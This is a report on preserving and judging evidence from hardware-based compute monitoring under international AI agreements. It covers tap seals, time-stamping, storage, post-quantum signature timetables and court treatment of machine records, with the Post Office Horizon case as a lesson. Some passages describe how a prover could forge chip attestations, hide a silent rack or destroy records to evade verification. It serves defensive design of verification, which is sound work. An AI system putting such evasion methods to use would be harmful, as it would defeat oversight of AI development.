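Seals cannot show whether a device was altered before the parties closed its housing. Baker and colleagues expect both sides to check the taps for hidden functions before sealing them, but the most thorough checks destroy the device. The usual answer is to make extra taps and let inspectors choose at random which taps to take apart. If a prover supplied 50 taps and had altered five, inspectors who dismantled ten would have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one altered tap. MIRI suggests making the optical parts easy to swap, so that inspectors can take any of them to a laboratory without notice.

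The file on the 14:05 hash should therefore begin months earlier, with photographs of the cabling, the tap's serial number, the seal numbers, and the results of a test in which both sides sent known traffic through the tap. Each repair needs an entry naming the technician and the seals broken and fitted, followed by a repeat of the test. If nobody can say who was at the rack for an hour in August, every hash the tap made from then until the next full inspection is weaker evidence, however good the signatures are.

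### Fixing the time

The tap does not send its own timestamp because, according to MIRI, the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message out of the data centre. Instead, an optical splitter sends the same light to both sides, and each records when the hash arrived, so they have duplicate recordings. Similarly, the IAEA and Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, share cameras and seals at many European plants, but each draws its own conclusions from the data.

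In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover can recompute every hash from its own copy of the traffic. An agreement could give it a day to object, and a prover that missed that deadline could not later claim before a tribunal that the tap had been faulty. Both sides could sign a daily receipt for the hashes they had received, so that neither could later produce a different list. MIRI also suggests that the taps could sign a running summary of their hashes, in case the prover drops one on its way to the verifier.

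If the two sides disagree about the time, a neutral party can settle it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, defines the usual procedure. The requester sends a hash of the record to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the record itself. The token doesn't identify the requester, so a tribunal still needs the tap's signature to know where the hash came from.

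A timestamp token proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. An attestation cannot be older than the verifier's challenge. If the verifier sent the challenge at 14:05:00 and the token reads 14:05:30, the chip signed its report within those 30 seconds.

Adams and colleagues recommend time-stamping a signature within minutes or hours, in case the signing key later leaks. If a vendor revokes a chip's certificate in May, a report time-stamped in March can't have been forged in May, so it keeps its value as long as nobody had copied the key by March. Often nobody knows when the key was stolen, and then the time-stamp helps less.

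The authority's key can also leak, and a thief could use it to backdate tokens, so every token signed with it becomes doubtful, including old ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of all its tokens, or that the user get tokens from two authorities. Two rival states could each choose one of the authorities.

### Storing and copying

ISO's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually cited as ISO/IEC 27037, distinguishes collection (taking the physical device) from acquisition (copying its data). At the silent rack, inspectors would have to copy the contents of working memory first, because a server loses them when the power goes off.

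The standard requires handling to be auditable, repeatable, reproducible and justifiable. A forensic result is repeatable if the same examiner can get it again with the same tools, and reproducible if someone else can get it with different tools. The first person to handle the device should be authorized, trained and qualified to do so. ISO wrote the guide for investigators who arrive after an incident, and it leaves out "forensic readiness", the advance preparation on which most compute evidence depends. It also leaves the weight of the evidence to national law. *CUSTOS* (2026) notes that hashes and signatures alone do not make a record admissible in American courts.

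The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, gives more practical detail. It is meant for people who gather public online material about war crimes and other abuses, but most of its storage rules would suit a data centre. When investigators collect an item, they compute its hash on a computer with an accurate clock and note who collected it. They keep the original untouched and analyse a separate working copy. Experts it cites recommend at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one kept elsewhere. Somebody should regularly recheck the hashes of random files, and a log should record each deletion, including who made it, when and why.

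Copying evidence files takes care, because even a small change can make a file fail its hash check. *Beyond Policy Engines* reports that four data files stopped matching their committed hashes because of a change in line endings, the invisible characters that separate lines of text. A custody log that noted the conversion would explain such a mismatch. An access log also helps when a change may have been deliberate. A failed hash check shows that a file has changed but not who changed it, and the access log can narrow the list of suspects, as long as none of them can edit the log.

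### When the accused party holds the records

In most proposals for AI agreements, the suspected party (the prover) holds the evidence, whereas police would normally hold it in a criminal case. The prover keeps the traffic and the weights because they are trade secrets, and the verifier has only hashes. If the prover destroys the traffic from 14:05, the verifier can still prove that something crossed the cable but may never learn what it was.

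Network traffic takes up so much storage that keeping copies only briefly is tempting. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. At full speed, one such link carries about 1,080 terabytes a day. The verifier's hashes of that traffic, at one per megabyte, would take up 35 gigabytes. MIRI mentions an American rule that required civilian agencies with the most advanced logging to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The White House budget office withdrew the rule in May 2026. In the inquiry outlined earlier, inspectors could arrive on the tenth day, a week after a 72-hour copy had expired.

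Honest operators lose files too. If a disk has a 1 per cent chance of failing within a year, a prover with one copy can plausibly blame the disk for a missing file. If the prover keeps copies on three disks that fail independently, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a million, even if nobody replaces broken disks. A mistaken command could still delete all three copies, so one should be kept where an ordinary administrator can't reach it.

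A missing record proves that the prover broke its duty to keep it, but not that the record would have revealed a forbidden run. Suppose one honest prover in 1,000 would have lost a rack's traffic records for the day in question, and one cheating prover in five would have destroyed them. The loss then has a likelihood ratio of 200, which raises a 0.1 per cent probability of cheating to about 17 per cent. That justifies a much closer look, but not a finding of a secret training run. The ratio would be lower if a fire had destroyed six months of records from the whole building, since a prover hiding one day's activity would rarely destroy that much.

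The agreement can penalize lost records, whatever the motive, by counting the missing period against the same annual budget as the hours of silent chips. Losing a month of records for all 10,000 chips would count as 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice a ceiling of 10^25.

A prover may also be able to recreate lost traffic. MIRI would let it keep the traffic reproducible instead of storing it, and a rerun that produces the committed hash is as good as the lost file. This requires rerunning the job exactly, with network software that divides the data into packets identically each time. MIRI refers to a demonstration of such software that researchers have yet to publish.

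| Remedy | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum retention, with a ban on all deletion once an inquiry opens | Routine deletion before anyone asks | The prover still controls the files |
| A copy under joint seal in the prover's building | Secret replacement or destruction | The prover can refuse to open it |
| An encrypted copy in escrow with a third party, with each side holding half of the key | Destruction by the prover | A leak could expose the weights |
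| A copy elsewhere of only the small files needed for a rerun | Loss of the settings and data order | Useless if the rerun isn't exact, or if the prover loses the data or starting weights |

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows the limits of joint seals. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings from some of its cameras. That September the two sides agreed that inspectors could replace the storage media and that the recordings would stay in Iran under joint seals. The seals would have shown tampering, but the IAEA could not watch the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had 27 of the cameras removed.

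Escrow would solve the access problem, but MIRI's design rules it out because confidential data may not leave the monitored building, even encrypted. The building that held the copies would also need extremely good security. Scher and Thiergart think it may be easy to check that a data centre can prevent chip theft, but harder to check that it meets the much higher level of security that weights require.

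A workable compromise would keep the bulky records in the prover's building under joint seal and put the small files in escrow. The agreement would have to treat refusing to open the seal like destroying the records, or the prover could use the seal to wait out the inquiry. The records and files should be kept for at least as long as the verifier may still open an inquiry, plus the time an inquiry takes.

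### More than one laboratory

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to produce results that an accused state will find hard to dismiss. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the plant's own representatives take a sample when inspectors ask for it, and inspectors analyse it on site where they can. If it has to go elsewhere, it goes to at least two independent accredited laboratories, so that one corrupt or careless laboratory can't decide the result. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* adds that the team divides the sample at the place of collection.

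MIRI's guarded room would do something similar for records. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster, with parts and software different from the others. If the results differed, the third cluster should help show which one went wrong. The parties could also mix in test records with known errors to expose any cluster that passed everything.

Files, unlike chemical samples, can be copied for each laboratory without loss. But every copy is another chance for the prover's secrets to leak, so MIRI would have the laboratories examine the records inside the prover's building. The prover would then control the doors and electricity where its opponents test the evidence, so the room would need joint guards and seals, as the taps do.

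By default, the room would release very little, perhaps only the hashes the verifier had challenged. For a tribunal to judge the result, the custody file should also identify the software each cluster ran and list every earlier attempt, including failed ones. Otherwise a party could repeat an analysis until it got a convenient answer.

### A checklist for a compute record

Doubts about a device affect every record it has made, so the questions about the device come first.

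1. Did both sides test the device and sign a description of its installation?
2. Do the seals, entry logs and repair records cover the whole period from installation to the disputed record?
3. Was the signing key on a register that both sides compiled before the dispute, and does anyone know a way to copy it?
4. Did two independent authorities time-stamp the signature within hours?
5. Do both sides hold the same list of hashes, with a signed receipt for that day?
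6. Does the file match its committed hash exactly, and if not, does the log explain why?
7. Could somebody other than the prover produce the file, or the inputs needed to recreate it?
8. Does the log name everyone who opened, copied or deleted the file?
9. Did separately built computers reach the same result, and does the custody file include the attempts that failed?
10. Does the file state which cables, chips and hours the device did not cover?

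## Keeping digital evidence verifiable for decades

An unaltered record can satisfy all ten questions on that checklist in 2026 and fail several in 2036. By then its certificates may have expired, the vendor may have closed the services that check them, and someone may have found a way to forge the signature. Agreements between states can last for decades, so the parties need a plan for keeping evidence verifiable after the technology behind it is no longer supported or secure.

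### Expired certificates and closed services

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists four results for a certificate in a GPU attestation check: valid, expired, invalid and revoked. An expired certificate doesn't suggest that anyone forged the report, but an appraiser that follows the ordinary rules will reject it. Expiry dates are also a poor guide to security. An IETF wiki page reproduces an NVIDIA certificate used to sign reference values for a network card. The certificate is valid from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039, but US federal standards will prohibit new signatures of its type after 2035.

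The revocation check causes a different problem because it depends on a current answer from Nvidia's online service. A tribunal ten years later will want to know the certificate's status on the day of the report, and the service may no longer exist. Intel says its own attestation service relies on Nvidia's to check GPU evidence and issues no result if Nvidia's is unavailable, so a shutdown at Nvidia could disable Intel's checks too. Verification tools also become outdated. An unofficial copy of Nvidia's code page shows that the company has already deprecated an earlier GPU verifier in favour of newer software.

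An inspectorate can avoid most of this by saving everything it needs to repeat the check offline. That includes the raw report, the challenge, the certificates, the signed revocation answers, the reference values and the checking tool's source code. If each report and its certificates total 10 kilobytes, a year of daily reports from 10,000 chips would take up about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

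### How hash functions weaken

The history of SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, suggests how much warning the parties might get. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang showed that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash would take much less work than the function's designers had intended. Anyone who followed the research then had twelve years to switch before researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same hash in 2017.

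Two files with the same hash help only someone who prepares both before committing to either. Nobody has yet made a new file to match someone else's existing hash, even for SHA-1. A SHA-1 commitment from 2000 is therefore still good evidence if something else proves its date. A commitment from 2020 is much weaker if the prover wrote the file, because by then the prover could have prepared a second file with the same hash.

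### NIST's timetable for signatures

Signatures face a greater threat than hashes. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate a signer's secret key from the public key, which certificates disclose. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two main families in use, both have this weakness. Nobody has built such a computer yet. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that Microsoft expects to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, though this is the company's forecast for its own product.

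The American standards agency NIST published its final timetable on 27 October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to quantum-resistant signatures by 31 December 2031. Users may keep a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed method for the stated purpose (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

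The agency's draft (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030. The final version covers RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). This change affects chips because the Nvidia certificate above uses one of the stronger sizes.

The rules bind American federal agencies, so an inspectorate elsewhere could ignore them. They also don't void old signatures in 2036. MeriTalk describes disallowance as a ban on applying new protection, and the draft defines a separate category, "legacy use", for checking existing signatures. But even if checking old signatures is still allowed, anyone who has the secret key can sign a new report and backdate it.

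### Whether AI chips can sign with post-quantum keys

Most servers that direct today's AI chips can't sign attestations with a post-quantum algorithm. Shen and Qin describe AMD's report-signing key as an elliptic-curve key. NVIDIA's documentation lists only an elliptic-curve signature for its network devices, and the company doesn't appear to have announced a GPU that signs attestations with a post-quantum algorithm.

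The most visible preparation is Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks its firmware. Microsoft founded the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the design, announced plans in *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* to use a post-quantum signature for secure start-up and attestation. According to Menting's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (2025), version 2.1 came out in October 2025 and includes that signature, now standardised as ML-DSA. Chipmakers still have to build the design into products, and data centres have to buy them. Moody and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier cryptographic changes had taken 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. At that pace, the first post-quantum standards, which NIST issued in August 2024, would be in full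 use between 2034 and 2044.

A firmware update might let an older chip produce post-quantum signatures, but it would not change the permanent code that starts the chip. On the H100, that code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. If a quantum computer revealed Nvidia's signing key, an operator could install firmware that reports false information, and the chip would accept it as genuine. According to MeriTalk, NIST advises that devices should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if their signature-checking code can't be updated and they will remain in service for many years.

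A live check of an attestation is sound as long as nobody can forge the signature on the day of the check, so older chips can keep reporting until a quantum computer can forge their signatures. But a tribunal may need to rely on a stored report years later, when such a computer may exist. The report can still be convincing evidence if an independent time-stamp proves that it predates that computer.

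### A 2025 report and a 2026 break

A published attack on a chip creates the same problem sooner. Suppose a server with an AMD Milan CPU sent a valid report in June 2025, and the inspectorate relied on it to close an inquiry. In May 2026, a published attack shows that operators of Milan servers can forge reports for any firmware version. The prover's rival then asks the inspectorate to reopen the inquiry.

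Without a time-stamp, the inspectorate can't show an outsider that the report isn't a recent forgery, because a forger could have copied the 2025 challenge and the approved measurements into it. A time-stamp from June 2025 rules out a recent forgery, and the rival must then argue that the prover could already forge reports eleven months before the attack became public.

The history of the flaw makes that argument plausible. Shen and Qin started from AMD's old security bulletins and worked out the cause by studying the firmware. Anyone with similar skills could have done the same after AMD's 2021 bulletin and told nobody. AMD also knew of the attack from January 2026, when Shen and Qin reported it.

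The table applies the illustrative rates from the earlier likelihood ratios to reports with different time-stamps.

| Independent time-stamp on the report | Who might have been able to forge it | Chance that a cheat gets a valid report | Likelihood ratio | A 30% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A laboratory that had followed up the bulletin in secret | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| March 2026 | Also anyone who received early warning | 20% | 5 | 8% |
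| After 12 May 2026 | Any operator of Milan servers | 80% | 1.2 | 26% |
| None | Same as after 12 May, whatever date the report gives | 80% | 1.2 | 26% |

The time-stamp preserves most of the report's value if the prover is an ordinary company, but makes little difference if the prover is a state whose laboratory may have found the flaw first.

Physical evidence can reduce the remaining doubt. One of Shen and Qin's two methods writes a new key permanently into the chip, so a laboratory examining the CPU years later might find it. Finding no such key would prove less, since the other method doesn't work this way. An agreement could still require operators to hand over retired CPUs instead of destroying them, at least for servers whose reports were used to close an inquiry.

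### Renewing a time-stamp before it fails

The time-stamp has a signature of its own, which will also become forgeable one day. The Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 internet standard known as RFC 4998, addresses this by adding a new time-stamp while the old one is still sound. For one attestation report, the steps might be:

2026: stamp 1 covers the report, its certificates and the revocation answers. The authority signs it with an elliptic-curve key.

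2030: stamp 2 covers stamp 1. The authority signs it with a post-quantum key.

In 2045 in this example, cryptographers find weaknesses in SHA-256, the hash function used in the first two stamps. A third stamp, made with a new hash function, covers the report and both earlier stamps.

In 2050 an examiner checks the stamps from newest to oldest. Stamp 3 shows that the report and the other two stamps existed in 2045, when SHA-256 was still secure. Stamp 2 shows that stamp 1 existed in 2030, before anyone could forge elliptic-curve signatures, so stamp 1 is genuine and dates the report to 2026. If the parties had skipped the 2030 stamp and a quantum computer had appeared in 2035, nobody could tell stamp 1 from a forgery made afterwards.

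The 2030 step takes little work because the authority needs only the old stamps, and one Merkle root can cover millions of them. The 2045 step takes more because someone has to reread every original file and compute its new hash. If the prover holds the files and the verifier has only hashes, the prover could submit the new hash of a different file. To prevent this, a computer that both sides trust would read each file once, compute both hashes, and accept the new one only if the old one matches the verifier's copy.

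Each side should renew the timestamps on its own copies, since a party that wants the evidence to fail might not renew them. It also makes sense to renew early, because a state that built a quantum computer might not announce it. New algorithms carry their own risk. According to Techzine, two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. SIKE was an encryption method, but a new signature scheme could also fail suddenly. To guard against this, the parties could obtain one timestamp signed with ML-DSA and another with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard built only from hash functions. NIST regards such combinations as temporary because they add cost and complexity, but an archive needs few signatures, so the extra cost would be small.

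### Storing the snapshots of one training run

Reports and stamps take up little space, but saved weights don't. Consider a run of 10^25 operations that trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 10,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it takes about 29 days. To repeat a training step, the verifier needs the weights and two running averages that a typical training method keeps for each weight. At four bytes for each number, that makes 12 bytes per parameter:

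size of one snapshot = 300 billion × 12 bytes = 3.6 terabytes

The total and the amount of computing needed to check a segment both depend on how often the prover saves a checkpoint. The last column assumes one rack of 72 chips working as efficiently as the original cluster.

| Interval | Snapshots in 30 days | Storage for one copy | Time to rerun one segment on 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4,320 | 16 petabytes | 23 hours |
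| 1 hour | 720 | 2.6 petabytes | 6 days |
| 1 day | 30 | 108 terabytes | 139 days |

Hourly snapshots are a reasonable compromise. For a cluster of 1,250 servers, three copies would fill about 260 disks of 30 terabytes each, or roughly one rack of storage. Sending one copy over a single 100-gigabit link at full speed would take two and a half days. The training text would add only perhaps 22 terabytes for 5.5 trillion tokens.

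### Preserving the means to repeat a step

Stored weights don't help a verifier that can no longer repeat the computation. Differences in hardware or software change the rounding, so an exact rerun needs more than the training program.

| What to preserve | Why | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of the same model, with spares | Another model may round differently | Chips fail in storage, and vendors stop making them |
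| GPU firmware and driver | They affect which operations the chip runs and how | Old versions have known security flaws |
| Mathematical and communication libraries, such as Nvidia's CUDA libraries, and the training framework, such as PyTorch | They help set the order in which the chips add numbers | The parties need the exact files, because rebuilding from source may give a different program |
| Operating system and all settings | Old libraries may not run on a new system | Operators often leave settings unrecorded |
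| A map of how the work was divided among the chips | It determines the order in which results from different chips are combined | 72 chips would have to imitate 10,000 |
| Training code, order of the data and random seeds | They define the step | They are the prover's trade secrets |

The example needs at least 45 H100s just to hold one snapshot in GPU memory, so a rack of 72 is close to the smallest useful set. Requiring old firmware conflicts with the rule that live chips must install security updates. The parties can follow both rules by running the preserved machines only in a guarded room with no outside connection.

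Emulation may eventually replace the old chips, although Cankaya has demonstrated it only for finished models. Until someone does the same for training, the verifier should do its reruns within a year or two, while the original hardware is still common. Several laboratories can then sign and time-stamp the results, which are much easier to preserve than a working cluster. Checking a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the original chips, but some types of proof rely on the same mathematics as elliptic-curve signatures, so they also need a time-stamp that predates quantum computers able to break them.

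### How long to keep each record

Records have to be kept until doubts about them are likely to have surfaced, which can take years. Nearly five years passed between AMD's bulletin and the published attack on Milan. If an agreement had let operators discard all records after three years, the evidence needed to clear or convict a prover would have been gone before anyone asked for it.

Ten years would cover a delay twice as long as that one. Hashes, receipts, signed reports and time-stamps are so small that the parties can keep them for the life of the agreement and ten years beyond. The prover could keep all the hourly snapshots for two years, then one a day for the next eight, which reduces the archive from 2.6 petabytes to 108 terabytes. The verifier should choose at random which snapshots to keep, and only when the two years are over. Rerunning one segment from daily snapshots would take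 the rack more than four months, so the verifier would do this only in a serious case.

Keeping weights for longer also gives thieves more time to steal them. The risk is greatest for encrypted copies in escrow, because someone could copy them now and decrypt them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. NIST expects ordinary secret-key encryption to withstand this at the usual strengths, but the method two parties use to agree on the secret key is vulnerable. Unlike time-stamps, which can be renewed later, escrow copies should have quantum-resistant key agreement from the beginning, because switching later would not protect files already stolen.

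## How courts and tribunals judge machine-made records

Even if a report still verifies after ten years, a court must decide separately whether to admit it and how much weight to give it. Admissibility is whether the court may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A judge could admit all 9,890 reports from the hypothetical cluster and still find that they prove almost nothing about hidden training. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 can be just as admissible as one with a ratio of 20.

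### American rules on authenticity and reliability

In an American federal court, a party that offers a record must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. For an attestation, an engineer could explain how the chip measures its firmware and signs the report.

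Since 2017, the engineer has often not needed to appear in court. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to submit a written certificate about the system instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, which the certifier typically authenticates by comparing the hashes of the copy and the original. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object. One certificate could describe the process that produced a year of daily reports from 10,000 chips, 3.65 million in all. It would establish only that the reports were authentic, so an opponent could still argue that they were irrelevant or wrong.

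*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authentication with reliability. In the DDRop attack, a genuine Intel processor signed a report containing a false measurement, so the report was authentic but unreliable.

Under Rule 702, a judge must find it more likely than not that an expert witness used reliable methods and applied them reliably. A party can avoid this test by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. The federal judiciary proposed a new Rule 707 that would close this gap by applying the expert standard to "machine-generated" evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule could also cover routine material such as geolocation data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the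 Federal Rules*. The Justice Department also opposed the rule.

On 7 May 2026 the committee that drafts the evidence rules declined to recommend proposed Rule 707 and decided to study a narrower version, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman 2026). The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

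The narrower draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that infers from power readings that a rack was training a model would fit this definition. A tool that compares two hashes probably would not, although a lawyer could argue that its PASS result is a decision. The strictest test would therefore apply to power-based detection, which appears to have no published false-positive rate.

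### European presumptions for time-stamps and seals

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 goes further than the American rules by telling courts what to presume about records from "qualified" services, whose providers must meet set requirements under the supervision of a national authority. If a record has a qualified time-stamp, courts presume that the date and time are accurate and the data intact. If it has a qualified electronic seal, which works like an organisation's signature, they presume that the data are intact and came from that organisation. A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries courts presume to be intact and in the right order. Courts may not reject a time-stamp or seal merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but unqualified ones carry no presumption.

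An inspectorate could therefore have a qualified provider time-stamp each day's attestations. An operator who disputed the date in an EU court would have to produce evidence against it. The chip's own signature would not ordinarily qualify as a seal, because Nvidia's certificate for a GPU key is not a qualified certificate. Even if it did, the presumption would cover only the report's origin and integrity, not whether the measurement inside is true or whether the chip did no forbidden work.

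### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts assume more broadly that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software worked, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

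Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to bar computer records from evidence unless the party offering them showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wanted the rule changed because cases might fail on technical requirements, according to the Law Gazette. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the section lapsed in 2000.

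By then the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each sale and payment. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

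Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, recorded only a difference between two figures. To convict, a court had to accept that the missing money had existed and that the subpostmaster was to blame for its loss. A court sent Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, to prison in 2010 when she was eight weeks pregnant.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about 8 a year to about 53. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases. A fault in the new software was more likely than a sudden sixfold rise in dishonesty among shopkeepers, but each court saw only its own defendant's case.

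In December 2019, in a lawsuit brought by the subpostmasters, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible, and had resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault.

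The later appeals revealed a 2013 memo in which a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had known of bugs and left them out of his expert evidence for the prosecution. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Parliament quashed hundreds more through an Act that took effect on 24 May 2024.

It is harder to say how much of this the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out in its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

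The presumption and the concealment reinforced each other, because a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence from inside Horizon, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* reports Fraser's point that the party with access to the system had no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable in it.

### Reform in 2026

The ministry asked for views on the presumption in early 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew it after the minister said the government was considering alternatives. In March she proposed a milder version, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the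 court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

Chakrabarti withdrew that one too. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, left a meeting with the impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also reported the minister as saying that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German law requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. The presumption still appears to be in force in December 2026.

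The English presumption that computers work properly would initially apply to an attestation from an AMD Milan server. The opponent could then cite Shen and Qin's published attack. That ought to be enough to show that the report may be false, and the party relying on it would then have to prove that it is accurate. A report from an H100 would be harder to challenge, because nobody has published a way to extract the chip's key.

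A new rule might not cover attestations. The ministry wants to include evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as breathalyser readings. The hashes in an attestation look more like captured data, while an appraiser's PASS or FAIL is a conclusion that software generates. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry's questions, proposed separate tiers of scrutiny for regulated rule-based devices, semi-automated technologies and complex probabilistic systems. Comparing hashes is rule-based, but no regulator checks the chips that do it, so attestations may not fit the first tier.

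### What an international tribunal would ask

A treaty dispute between two states may go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The ICJ has very few rules that exclude evidence, and its judges decide freely how much weight to give each item. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the British navy had swept Albanian waters for mines without Albania's consent. The ICJ held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still considered what the navy had found. The ICJ would therefore almost certainly admit a chip attestation, with or without an engineer's certificate, and the states would argue about its weight.

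The ICJ requires stronger proof for graver charges. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, including proof that the state was responsible. It found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but did not attribute the killings to Serbia. For the separate charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the ICJ required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation and ruled against Serbia.

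No court has decided whether an accusation of secret training would be a charge of exceptional gravity. If it were, the inquiry into the silent rack might fail even after reaching a 96 per cent probability of evasion, because the remaining 4 per cent chance of an innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with a requirement for "fully conclusive" evidence. Breaking a duty to switch off silent chips is a less serious charge and easier to prove. An agreement could also set its own standard of proof, so the parties would not have to argue about which one applies.

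Corfu Channel is the better guide to circumstantial evidence. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and Britain could not show who had laid them. The ICJ refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they lay in its territory. But Albania's exclusive control of the area made direct proof difficult, so the ICJ allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

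The ICJ judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts appointed by the court had visited the coast and found that lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines.

A verifier could build a similar case against a prover that controls its own data centre. It might show that the silent rack drew full power, that the supposedly broken switch worked, and that the committed training record omitted the rack. Experts could then test whether any fault would produce all three. The case is vulnerable to doubt about each piece of evidence, because a declared job with an incomplete log and an intermittent fault in the switch would together explain the same facts.

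### What the accused must be able to test

During the debate on the Victims and Courts Bill, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. In an AI dispute, the accused prover has the machines but not their design, which is held by a vendor that may be in the accuser's country.

| What the accused needs | What it could show | Who has it | Likely objection |
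|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware source code and build instructions | Errors in how the chip measures itself, and whether the approved hash matches the published program | Chip vendor | Trade secrets; attackers could use the code |
| Error rates | How often compliant machines fail the same check | Vendor and other operators | Customers' confidentiality |
| Fault reports, revocation logs and lists of known flaws | Whether the same problem has occurred elsewhere | Vendor | Some flaws may not have a fix yet |
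| The raw report and the appraiser's rules | Whether the verdict follows from the evidence | Inspectorate or checking service | The rules may reveal secret tests |
| Its own expert, with chips of the same model | Whether an innocent fault can reproduce the result | The accused, if it can get the chips | Export controls and security clearance |

The third row would have mattered most to the subpostmasters, because Fujitsu's error log contained the evidence they needed. A vendor's records can matter just as much in an attestation dispute. For example, an operator accused because of Intel's mistaken update requirement would need Intel's records to show the mistake.

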